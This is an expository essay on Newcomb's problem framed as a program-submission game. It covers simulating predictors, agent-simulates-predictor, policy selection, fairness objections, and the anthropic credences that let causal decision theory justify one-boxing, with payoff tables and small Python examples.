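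Under Nozick's rule, which treats anyone expected to randomise as a two-boxer, a program that one-boxes with probability 0.999 earns an average of $1, while one that always one-boxes earns $1,000,000. Neal calls this rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. In a program-submission game, the designer also needs a way to identify programs that randomise. If the designer uses the memory check, a program that reads a random bit but always one-boxes finds an empty box, so payoffs no longer depend only on behaviour. Recording the draws is better where possible, because it makes randomising unprofitable without banning it.

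Neal's own case lies between one simulation and full knowledge of p. A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several and go with the majority. Suppose it runs three, and the real player and all three simulated players one-box independently with the same probability p. The chance that at least two of the simulations one-box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the average payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives 6,000,000p(1 − p) = 1,000. The solution that maximises the payoff is p ≈ 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 games. The average payoff is then $1,000,000.08, or eight cents more than for certain one-boxing.

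The eight-cent gain is possible because a single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority. Taking both boxes once in 6,000 games adds about 17 cents to the average. The opaque box is empty only if two or more simulations take both boxes, which happens about once in 12 million games and lowers the average by about 8 cents. With five simulations, the same calculation gives a best p of about 0.994 and a gain of about $3.87. As the number of simulations grows, the majority almost always matches the likelier act, and the possible gain approaches $500.

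| How the predictor treats a program that one-boxes with probability p | Average payoff | Best p |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it once, with the same recorded draws | 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) | 1 |
| Runs it once, with separate draws | 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) | 1 |
| Takes the majority of three runs with separate draws | 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p) | about 0.99983 |
| Knows p and predicts the likelier act | 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p) if p is above 0.5 | just above 0.5 |
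| Leaves the box empty if p is neither 0 nor 1 | 1,000(1 − p) if it randomises | 1 |

### Copying a program and copying a person

Engineers design digital computers so that anyone can copy their state exactly, even though the hardware obeys quantum physics. Neal therefore accepts that a predictor could forecast a digital player perfectly, but only if the player's surroundings are artificial too. If the program receives video from the outside world, the predictor has to forecast the video as well.

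A human player's surroundings are harder to reproduce. Neal's predictor would have to simulate the room where the player deliberates, because the choice might depend on whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. The room would also have to be isolated from the outside world, and perfect isolation may be impossible. Under classical physics, the predictor could in principle measure every molecule in the player's brain to any precision without disturbing the player. Quantum physics doesn't allow this. By the no-cloning theorem, no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state and leave the original intact.

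How much this matters depends on how sensitive human decisions are to small physical details, which nobody knows. Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) raised the possibility that accurate simulation is impossible in principle if quantum effects are crucial to how the brain works. His 2026 argument doesn't depend on quantum effects in the brain. He thinks a simulation could probably produce a conscious being very like the player. But some players' choices might depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface, or on the exact timing of a reaction, so he doubts that copies of them would be reliable.

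Aaronson thinks quantum randomness alone is not an obstacle. A predictor that knew the quantum state of a player's brain could calculate the probability of each choice, and his formula shows that the player should still one-box. But he acknowledges that the no-cloning theorem might prevent the predictor from learning that state.

Aaronson and Lloyd also disagree about how much of a person the predictor needs to copy. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson calls the prediction task "you-complete", meaning that reliable prediction would require a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of the player. In an example from his blog post, a player remembers a counsellor at summer camp and some forbidden candy bars, counts the letters in three of the names and phrases involved, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. The predictor has to reproduce the memory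 to forecast that choice. Lloyd, by contrast, expects that simulating the decision-making process typically takes less computation than simulating the whole organism.

Wolfgang, a commenter on *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, made a similar objection. He argued that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, which might depend on only a small part of the brain. If Aaronson's argument for one-boxing became famous, he added, the predictor could check whether the player had heard of it and accepted it. Aaronson replied that a player could base the choice on any feeling or childhood memory, so a predictor that is reliable for everyone has to be able to reproduce all of them. Wolfgang's shortcut would work for players with settled opinions but not for the player who counts letters. The predictor can copy the whole of a digital program, so it doesn't need to identify which parts matter.

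## When the submitted program can run the predictor

The rules of a program-submission game are public, so a submitter can copy the predictor's code into the program. The program can then compute its own forecast, which tells it what is in the opaque box. One thing it could do with that information is act against the forecast:

```
def rebel(situation):
    if predict(rebel, situation) == "one box":
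        return "two boxes"
    return "one box"
```

Here `predict` stands for whatever method the predictor uses. If that method is simulation, the predictor forecasts `rebel` by running it. `rebel` first calls `predict` on itself, which starts a second copy, which calls `predict` again, and so on. No copy ever reaches a return statement, so the predictor never fills the box and the game never ends.

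Suppose `predict` uses some other method and always returns an answer. `rebel` takes both boxes if the answer is "one box" and only one if the answer is "two boxes", so the forecast is wrong either way.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), by the philosopher Amanda Askell, traces this kind of conflict to assuming both that some process accurately predicts every process and that some process defies any prediction it receives about itself. Askell compares the conflict to the halting problem and the grandfather paradox. One person can play both roles if they are very good at predicting their own actions and tend to do the opposite of their final prediction.

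A predictor that announces only what it can prove can also make no forecast. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that contradicting such a predictor makes its forecasts impossible rather than wrong, so it may never issue one.

The previous section's limit of a million steps on each run ends the loop. Before `rebel` can answer, it has to run a copy of itself for a million steps, which uses up its own million. Both runs time out and count as two-boxing, so the forecast is correct and the submitter gets $1,000. But if the real run may take a billion steps, `rebel` has time to compute the forecast, which is "two boxes" by default, and then takes one box. The forecast is wrong, but that box is empty, so the submitter gets nothing.

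A predictor can be perfect only over a set of programs that excludes any program able to compute the forecast and then contradict it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) draw a similar distinction for a deterministic universe in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. An observer outside the universe could in principle predict all its future states, but determinism doesn't guarantee that a predictor inside it could. In a program-submission game, hiding the predictor's output doesn't put the predictor outside in this sense, because a program with enough time can recompute the output itself.

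### Agent simulates predictor

`rebel` loses money because its author wrote it to be contrary. In April 2010 the AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed a problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which an agent that only tries to make money also loses out by computing the predictor's forecast. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it completely. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it understands how the agent makes decisions and can reason about the agent's code.

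Slepnev formalized the problem with separate proof-length limits, M for the agent and N for the predictor, where N is much smaller than M. The agent lists every proof up to length M, looks for statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff", and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor lists every proof up to length N and looks for a proof of what the agent will do. It also has an axiom that the agent lacks, that the agent's proof system is consistent. Slepnev did not specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof. The simplest completion is that it fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent one-boxes, and otherwise leaves it empty.

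The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The predictor's search is finite, and M is large enough for the agent to write out the whole search as a proof. (The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with N, so M has to be enormous by comparison.) The agent therefore proves that the opaque box contains some definite amount X, which is either $0 or $1,000,000.
2. The agent concludes that one-boxing yields X and two-boxing yields X + $1,000.
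3. It takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can't carry out the agent's search, but it doesn't need to. Steps 1 to 3 lead to two-boxing whatever X is, and the argument is short enough to fit within N. The axiom rules out the possibility that the agent's proofs contradict one another and lead it somewhere else.
5. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

A program that consists of the single instruction to return "one box" gets $1,000,000, because the predictor easily proves what it will do.

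Every statement the agent proves is true. "If I one-box, I get $0" is true because the agent doesn't one-box, and in ordinary logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is always true. The agent loses the money at step 2, where it uses the same X under both hypotheses. X is fixed by then, but its value depends on how the agent reasons, including at step 2. The agent compares two actions while holding its own procedure constant, even though the predictor responds to that procedure.

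Having enough computing power to run the predictor doesn't by itself make a program lose. The predictor fills the box for a program that runs it in full, ignores the answer and returns "one box". A short proof shows that the predictor's search must end, so the predictor can prove that this program one-boxes.

| Submitted program | What the predictor proves | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
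| Returns "one box" at once | It one-boxes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Runs the predictor, ignores the forecast, returns "one box" | It one-boxes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Searches all proofs up to length M for the best payoff | It two-boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| Runs the predictor and does the opposite (`rebel`) | Nothing | Empty | $0 |

The program in the second row works out that the opaque box is full and then leaves $1,000 behind. Many causal decision theorists would call that irrational at the moment of choice, even if such programs earn more. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz similarly holds that two-boxing is rational in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxers end up richer. A program that has computed the predictor's forecast is in much the same position as a player looking into a transparent box.

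The result also depends on whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger axioms. Suppose the agent reasons in standard set theory, while the predictor searches for proofs in ordinary arithmetic, now without a bound. Set theory proves that everything provable in arithmetic is true, so the agent can prove, without learning the forecast, that the predictor will forecast one-boxing exactly when the agent one-boxes. It concludes that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, and it takes one box. If they exchange axioms and the predictor's search is bounded instead of the agent's, the agent can no longer prove that the forecast will be right. It can still compute the forecast, and knowing it leads the agent to end up with $1,000.

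### Choosing a policy early

An agent that loses money by deciding after it has computed the forecast could instead decide beforehand how to behave. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) develops this idea for agents that use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor for a small number of stages, f(n), and uses the resulting rough beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for a much larger number of stages, n, and the policy determines how it acts on the better beliefs. One of Demski's suggestions is f(n) = log n. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that could run the inductor for a million stages would choose its policy after about 20.

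In Demski's version of agent simulates predictor, the agent chooses its policy at time f(n), and the predictor has time g(n), which is less than n. By time n the agent can see exactly what the predictor does. But at time f(n) it doesn't yet know the forecast, so it can still treat the forecast as depending on the policy, and it chooses to one-box. If f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n), the predictor can reproduce this choice and respond to it.

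The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the best policy one-boxes just over 95% of the time and earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the best policy always one-boxes.

Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it depends entirely on f, and the theory includes no rule for choosing f. An agent that chooses its policy too late already knows the forecast, while one that chooses too early has beliefs too crude to identify a sensible policy. The guarantees hold only in the limit, and the agent takes longer to approach them when f grows more slowly.

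Commenters on Demski's post tried to get around the trade-off. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the start and decide as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the inductor couldn't recognise them then because its initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough. Richard Ngo proposed an even earlier stage that decides how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who had worked on a similar scheme, replied that adding stages gives more protection against learning too much but also gives more control to a first stage that knows very little. He thinks no general solution exists, because an agent would have to know in advance which information it will be better off without.

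Policy selection also seems to fail on the Troll Bridge problem. An agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge safely, but a troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of 0, whenever the agent is acting at random to explore. Demski sketches an argument, based on Löb's theorem (a result about what a proof system can prove about its own proofs), that the agent will eventually conclude that crossing yields 0 and stop crossing except when it explores. A slower f would only delay this. He hadn't checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

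In a program-submission game, the submitter already does some of this work by choosing a program before the predictor makes its forecast. A submitter who knows the game can submit the one-line program. Policy selection matters when the submitter doesn't know which game the program will face and so wants to submit a general-purpose reasoner.

### Deciding before the forecast is known

Nesov's 2012 post suggests another way to keep the forecast from influencing the decision. His predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and forecasts two-boxing if it finds none. The agent first runs a short proof search. If that search proves that the predictor will forecast one-boxing, the agent takes both boxes.

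This looks self-defeating, and Slepnev asked in the comments whether the predictor would then just forecast two-boxing. Nesov's idea is that the threat never has to take effect. This predictor forecasts one-boxing only if it has proved that the agent one-boxes. If the agent's short search also proved that forecast, the agent would two-box, and the predictor would have proved something false. So as long as both reason soundly, the short search can't prove that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. It may still prove that if the agent one-boxes, the predictor forecasts one-boxing. This shows that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and the agent acts on it immediately.

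Wei Dai objected that an agent that lists all proofs up to some length must eventually find the one that consists of simulating the predictor. Nesov agreed that such a proof exists but said the agent decides long before reaching it, after a tiny fraction of the steps it could take. An early decision may also be simple enough for the weak predictor to foresee.

The agent gives up most of its computing power in exchange. This is worthwhile in this game but not in one where finding the best action takes a long calculation, so the agent needs some way to tell which kind of game it is in. Dai similarly asked how the agent is supposed to know which parts of the world are opponents whose behaviour it should avoid predicting. Nesov suggested that it might avoid predicting any facts at all, provided it could still work out what would follow from each of its actions. But he was offering a trick rather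 than a complete decision procedure, and one of the open problems he listed was to prove that both agent and predictor end up with one-boxing.

### Whether the problem is fair

Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (January 2019) also raised the possibility that the agent's $1,000 may not reveal any fault in its reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem on the grounds that only the player's decision affects the payoff. Leong doubted that this defence works here, since a weak predictor can forecast an agent only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough.

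The table above supports him. `rebel` and the one-line program both return "one box" on the game's only input, but `rebel` earns nothing and the one-line program earns $1,000,000. The payoffs therefore don't depend only on behaviour. The box would also be empty for a program that one-boxes after a calculation too complicated for the predictor to analyse.

Four replies to Leong differ on what fairness requires. According to one, a problem is fair if it captures something about the real world, and the agent-simulates-predictor problem came from a bargaining game. In that game, a human and a powerful predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human writes 9, confident that the predictor will foresee it. The predictor does, and writes 1 because any higher number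 would earn it nothing. The human therefore gets $9 and the predictor $1, even though the human is worse at predicting. If the predictor were known to write 5 whatever it foresaw, the human would do best to write 5 too.

Another reply comes from someone who had defined three classes of fair problems, one of which consists of programs that can consult an oracle for the halting problem. Agent simulates predictor fits none of them, and the commenter knew of no satisfactory class made up of ordinary programs. A further reply discusses unfair problems in general and doesn't say whether this is one of them. Its author finds a problem unfair if it needs a predictor that is, as far as anyone knows, physically impossible, such as one that never errs. Demands so specific that no general method could always satisfy them seem fairer to this commenter, because people meet such demands in real life. (The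 commenter recommends spending time with a toddler.)

The remaining reply is to make the problem fair by having the agent play many rounds against a predictor that learns from earlier ones. If the agent follows a consistent policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, whatever the agent's source code looks like, so only behaviour matters. However, repetition also gives the agent an ordinary causal reason to one-box, since taking one box now makes the predictor more likely to fill the opaque box in later rounds. Drescher's agent has no such reason because it plays only once.

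Leong wrote that life is often unfair and people have to deal with it as best they can, so he wasn't proposing to ignore unfair problems. Theorists who reject the problem as unfair can stop counting it against the agent's decision theory, but a submitter who agrees with them will still earn $999,000 more by submitting the one-line program.

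## Choosing the program to submit and deciding from inside it

Only the submitter of the one-line program makes a decision, and does so before the predictor acts. But a submitter might instead hand in a program that works out what to do each time it runs, for example by comparing the expected causal consequences of each action. The submitter still chooses the program before the prediction, when CDT and EDT both favour one that one-boxes. The program then makes a second decision when it runs. By that time the predictor has already filled the box, so the causal argument for taking both boxes applies again.

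A program that follows this argument earns $1,000, so a submitter who follows CDT won't submit a program that applies CDT in the usual way. Boaz, commenting on Aaronson's post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, described Newcomb's problem similarly. He said that a person freely chooses a circuit and then has to give it to the predictor, so choosing a one-boxing circuit is clearly best.

In the same comments, Robin Hanson called the problem a standard case of time-inconsistent choice, because the best act at the boxes differs from the best disposition to have just before the predictor collects its last data. Aaronson agreed, but said the problem is strange because it treats those two moments as identical. A program-submission game separates them by setting a time for submission.

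### Which predictions a commitment can affect

CDT recommends committing to one-box only when the commitment can influence the prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* with a predictor that reads the player's DNA at birth. A commitment made after that cannot affect the prediction, so CDT recommends two-boxing even to someone who is deciding what to commit to. CDT would recommend one-boxing only to an imagined player who could choose their own genes before birth.

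CDT and EDT agree about which program to submit only when the predictor responds to the submitted program. Suppose instead that the predictor studies the submitter's earlier work, fills the box before receiving the program, and is right 95% of the time. The submitted program then has no effect on whether the box is full, so CDT recommends a two-boxing program. EDT still recommends a one-boxing program, because it assigns that program an expected value of $950,000 and a two-boxing program only $51,000.

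A CDT program that can edit its own code faces the same limit. If it rewrites itself at noon, it has a causal reason to make itself one-box against predictors that will copy its code after noon, but not against a predictor that copied its code that morning, even if that predictor correctly predicted the rewrite.

### Professor Causey and the electrical outlets

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, and causal theorists answer that the two groups faced different boxes. Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, a one-act play, shows how strange this answer can look to an outsider. Professor Causey works in a building where each electrical outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether that person will touch it. The prediction determines what the outlet will do:

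| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Person doesn't touch it | Stronger shock | Nothing |
| Person touches it | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |

Touching an outlet is better in both columns, so Causey puts his finger in every one he passes and gets a shock every time. Nobody has ever heard the melody. A visitor, Ms Neutra, observes that children, animals and first-year students walk past unharmed, while the experts in avoiding shocks keep getting shocked.

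Elga lists three replies that a causal theorist could make. The first is that every outcome available to Causey involved a shock, so he did well to choose the milder one. Opponents can dispute this notion of availability. The second is that Causey should become someone who leaves the outlets alone, or find another job, but that this is a criticism of Causey, not of CDT. The third is that the outlets look ordinary, and readers judge Causey as if they were. Opponents can answer that sticking a finger in an ordinary outlet is foolish because people who do it usually get shocked, which is equally true of these outlets.

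The reply about available outcomes is accurate for a running two-boxing program. When its choice counts, the box is empty, so the program can earn only $1,000 or nothing. The reply about turning into someone else describes what a submitter does by choosing a different program.

Elga's next scene makes EDT look just as bad. Professor Evidentia is about to shock Neutra with a stun gun for Neutra's own good. Last week, a device predicted whether Evidentia would do this, and it gave Neutra 20 shocks if it predicted that she would refrain. Evidentia doesn't know whether Neutra received those shocks, but shocking her today would be strong evidence that she didn't. Neutra remembers what happened and tries to tell her, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. Either answer would convince Evidentia that today's shock was pointless, so she would refrain, and the device would have predicted that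 and given Neutra the 20 shocks.

Elga thinks the two situations differ only in inessential details, so anyone who would leave the outlets alone should also fire the stun gun. He suspects the details mislead our intuitions in at least one of the cases, but he doesn't conclude that both theories are wrong. He asks defenders of either theory to explain why the opposing intuition is so tempting.

According to Neal, the philosopher John Pollock answered the question about riches differently, by imagining a predictor that relies on a gene. If half of all decision-makers have each version of the gene, a rational person who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 half the time and $1,000 otherwise, for an average of $501,000. Neal objects that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because rational two-boxers would not expect the opaque box to be empty. Pollock's answer also fails against exact simulation,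 because a deterministic two-boxing program earns $1,000 every time.

### Which of the two runs is this?

A causal argument for one-boxing also applies inside the running program. Both calls in the eight-line world function give the program the same text, so nothing in its input shows whether the current call is the prediction or the choice. If the current call is the prediction, returning "one box" causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box.

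Aaronson made this argument about people in his 2005 blog post. A player might pinch themselves to prove they are the real one, but the simulated player would do the same and reach the same conclusion. Likewise, any test a deterministic program runs gives the same result in both calls.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* is a forum post by a mathematics student who arrived at the argument independently. Some commenters objected that a decision theory which lets a choice affect an earlier prediction is no longer causal. The student replied that the predictor simulates the player, the simulated player decides, the predictor fills the box, and then the real player decides. The simulated decision comes before the box is filled, so the influence runs forward in time. Another commenter compared the player's uncertainty to knowing that one is descended from a famous person but not whether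 one is a grandchild or a great-grandchild, a kind of ignorance that causes no trouble for CDT.

Neal works out the payoffs. The program doesn't know whether its own run is real or simulated, and it doesn't know what the other run returns, so there are four cases:

| | This run is real, other run one-boxes | This run is real, other run two-boxes | This run is simulated, other run one-boxes | This run is simulated, other run two-boxes |
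|---|---|---|---|---|
| This run one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| This run two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because one-boxing is better in the two simulated cases. The gain from one-boxing depends only on whether this run is real or simulated, so CDT doesn't need to estimate what the other run does. With a credence of 1/2 in each possibility, the expected gain is

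0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

EDT also takes this run's choice as evidence about the other run's. Let R be the probability that the two runs agree, which is also the predictor's accuracy. The values are then

One-boxing: $1,000,000 × R + $1,001,000 × (1 − R)/2

Two-boxing: $1,000 × R + $1,001,000 × (1 − R)/2

The last terms cancel, so EDT favours one-boxing by $999,000 × R. With an exact predictor this is $999,000, which is also what a submitter gains by replacing a two-boxing program with a one-boxing one. CDT gives half as much, $499,500, because it counts the effect of only one of the two runs at a time.

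The argument doesn't need a credence as high as 1/2. Let s be the program's credence that it is in the simulated run. CDT favours one-boxing if s × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000, which means if s exceeds 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. A submitter could write this reasoning into a program:

```
def possibly_simulated(situation):
    s = 0.5                    # credence that this run is the prediction
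    gain = s * 1000000
    loss = (1 - s) * 1000
    if gain > loss:
        return "one box"
    return "two boxes"
```

This program earns $1,000,000 in the eight-line game. If the submitter changes s to 0, the program follows ordinary causal decision theory and earns $1,000.

The argument also works in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the player seems to know too much to benefit from it. The predictor simulates the program on the input "full". A run on "full" could therefore be the simulation, which gives the program a causal reason to leave the $1,000 behind. A run on "empty" must be real, because the predictor never simulates that input, so the program takes both boxes. One-boxing on "full" and two-boxing on "empty" also earned the most when the predictor had a 1% error rate.

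In counterfactual mugging, the program receives "heads" either because the coin landed heads and it must decide whether to pay $100, or because the coin landed tails and the predictor is testing it. Each toss leads to exactly one run, so the credence in each case is 1/2. The expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as the submitter calculated before the toss.

### If the simulated run has no interest in the payoff

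These calculations assume that a simulated player wants the real player to get the money. Aaronson states this assumption in his comments. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* describes it as a possible failure point, but suggests that a designer would want to build an agent that cares about the real player's payoff.

Neal considers a simulated player who cares nothing about the real one. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice, whatever the simulated player does. The choice then matters only if the player is real, and the usual disagreement returns, with EDT recommending one box and CDT recommending two.

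He finds such indifference bizarre, since the two players have nearly identical thoughts and neither can rule out being the real one. He also doubts that it is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" and not about others who closely resemble them would have no reason to care about their own future self.

CDT can recommend one-boxing even if the simulated player cares only a little about the real player's winnings. Suppose the simulated player values each dollar the real player gets at c dollars. If the player assigns credence 1/2 to being simulated and 1/2 to being real, CDT recommends one-boxing when c × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, so c only has to be above 0.001.

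For a submitted program, the assumption is a design decision. The submitter receives the money, not either run of the program. The submitter defined `gain` to count dollars in the real game, and writing `gain = 0` instead would leave the submitter $999,000 worse off.

Neal's argument for human players also assumes that a detailed simulation would be conscious. Someone who thinks a simulated person would have no experiences can conclude from their own experience that they are real. In that case, Neal would treat the simulation like a statistical forecast based on categories of people, and he thinks two-boxing is right against such forecasts. The argument for programs doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness, because it requires only that the code can't distinguish the simulated call from the real one.

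### A predictor that is right 75% of the time

Many predictors are less reliable than an exact simulation and may not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues ask whether one can describe any Newcomb-like problem as if it contained simulations, so that CDT supports the ex ante optimal policy. They start with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. In advance, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and two-boxing has one of $251,000.

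One can model this predictor as tossing a fair coin. On tails it simulates the player and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes, while on heads it fills the box at random without a simulation. A one-boxer finds the box full in all of the tails cases and half of the heads cases, or 75% of the time.

This leaves open how confident the player should be of being in the simulation. There is one run on heads and two on tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between the two wakings. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

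"Halfers" argue that the player was certain to face the boxes at least once, so facing them is no evidence about how the coin landed. They assign tails a credence of 1/2 and split it equally between its two runs, so their credence in being simulated is 1/4. "Thirders" weight each run by how often it occurs, which gives each of the three possible runs a credence of 1/3.

Both probabilities are far above 1/1001, so CDT one-boxes with either. The expected gain is $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders. Multiplying the thirder's gain per run by the average of 1.5 runs gives $499,000, the ex ante difference between $750,000 and $251,000.

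The choice of rule makes a practical difference when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose it simulates the player with probability e and otherwise fills the box at random, so its accuracy is 1/2 + e/2. A thirder's credence in being simulated is e/(1 + e), which exceeds 1/1001 when the accuracy is above 0.5005, the same threshold above which one-boxing is the better policy in advance. A halfer's credence is only e/2, which reaches 1/1001 at an accuracy of about 0.501. Against a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5007, a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes, although always one-boxing would earn $400 more on average.

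This agreement between thirding and the ex ante policy is an instance of a 1997 result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. When the only other decision-makers that depend on an agent are exact copies of it, the ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable under CDT with thirding. This means that if the agent expects every other run to follow the policy, it has no causal reason to deviate in this one.

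### Twins and three simulations

Cooper and colleagues also consider a more complicated form of dependence. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank and face a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs match the table in the first section, except that mutual defection gives each twin 2 instead of 1. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming new memories, and she chooses on two separate awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times.

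Dorothea thinks Theodora reasons much as she does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is 1/6 if Dorothea always defects and 5/6 if she always cooperates. The formula describes what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each awakening, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. With two awakenings there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder in Dorothea's position has a credence of 6/7 that she is simulated.

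A simulated Dorothea influences Theodora only if the other two simulations disagree with each other. If they all cooperate for certain, one defection doesn't change the majority, while the real Dorothea gains 2 by defecting. Certain cooperation is therefore not ratifiable. Three other policies are:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ratifiable? | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 2.08 |
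| about 0.36 | Yes | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | Yes | 2.19 |
| 1 | No | 2.08 |

The best possible policy, cooperating with probability 0.88, is ratifiable, as the theorem guarantees, but so is the worst, cooperating with probability 0.36. If Dorothea expects to follow the worst policy, she has no causal reason to change. The possibility of being simulated can therefore justify the best policy without leading an agent to choose it. A similar problem arises with the earlier predictor that follows the majority of three simulations, because an agent who expects all the program's other runs to two-box can't gain by one-boxing alone.

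### Which kinds of dependence simulations can model

The formula for Theodora works because a finite number of samples of Dorothea's behaviour can produce it. According to Cooper and colleagues, this is possible exactly when the formula can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients in the agent's action probabilities. F qualifies despite its minus sign because the probability of defecting counts as a separate variable. The number of simulations must be at least the degree of the polynomial.

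The polynomial 4p(1 − p), for example, fails the condition. A twin who cooperates with this probability always cooperates when p is 1/2 and never does when p is 0. If she relied on samples, she would have to defect whenever every sample was a defection, since that is all she would see when p is 0. But when p is 1/2, N samples are all defections with probability (1/2)^N, so she would sometimes defect when she is supposed to cooperate for certain.

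In another version of the story, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects the probability that Theodora cooperates on both awakenings to be the same, so the probability on each awakening is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. No polynomial equals that function, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate whenever the medicine leaves her in control, which gives an expected payoff of 2.9.

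Cooper and colleagues offer two ways to handle such cases. If the dependence is continuous, simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes by using more samples, and their optimal policies approach those of the original problem. If it is also differentiable, one can use a model that is accurate only for small changes around the policy Dorothea expects to follow. When that policy is to cooperate with certainty, one simulation per awakening is enough. She then has credence 2/3 that she is one of Theodora's simulations, where cooperating gains 1.2, and credence 1/3 that she is the real Dorothea, where it loses 1.6. Cooperating gains about 0.27 on average, so it is ratifiable.

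The credences in these models are partly arbitrary. In the earlier story, Theodora could run a fourth simulation on each awakening and ignore it. This would raise Dorothea's credence in being simulated from 6/7 to 8/9, but the ratifiable policies would stay the same because each simulation would have less influence on average. This arbitrariness makes it hard to interpret 6/7 as the probability that Dorothea is in a simulation, especially if Theodora is an ordinary person who isn't running any.

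Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something is certain to act as an agent does, the agent should perhaps treat it as a possible version of itself, even if it isn't a simulation. Neal wouldn't extend the argument this far, since he recommends two-boxing against predictors that only sort people into categories. In a program-submission game, the rules specify whether the predictor runs the program. If it does, the program's credence that it is being simulated corresponds to an actual run. If the predictor instead searches the program's text or looks for a proof, a credence of 1/2 relies on Cooper and colleagues' broader suggestion.

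### Cases where no such belief helps

All these methods require the dependence to be at least continuous. To show why, Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that poisons a bottle of wine if the agent has any positive probability of drinking it. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1, leaving the wine is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose the agent expects never to drink. If it is the real agent, the wine in front of it is safe, so drinking would gain 1. If it is part of the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will leave the wine alone either way. The agent therefore has a reason to drink if it gives any credence to being the real agent, so never drinking isn't ratifiable.

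To avoid this result, an agent would need a strange theory of its own location. It could be sure that it is not the real agent, although the real agent certainly exists. It could deny that choosing to drink makes the real agent more likely to drink. Or it could believe that the bottle might be poisoned, even though that never happens under its policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT is compatible with never drinking only if the agent's theory has at least one of these features.

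The difficulty comes from the jump when the probability of drinking rises above zero, because no finite number of simulations can establish that a program drinks with probability exactly zero. If the predictor instead ran one simulation with separate random draws, the payoff from drinking with probability p would be p(1 − p) − 100p². The best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202.

The methods also require each run to randomise independently, but the designer of an exact prediction game may give both runs the same recorded bits. Cooper and colleagues use a game to show what can go wrong. A program may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither for free. The predictor simulates the program and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random.

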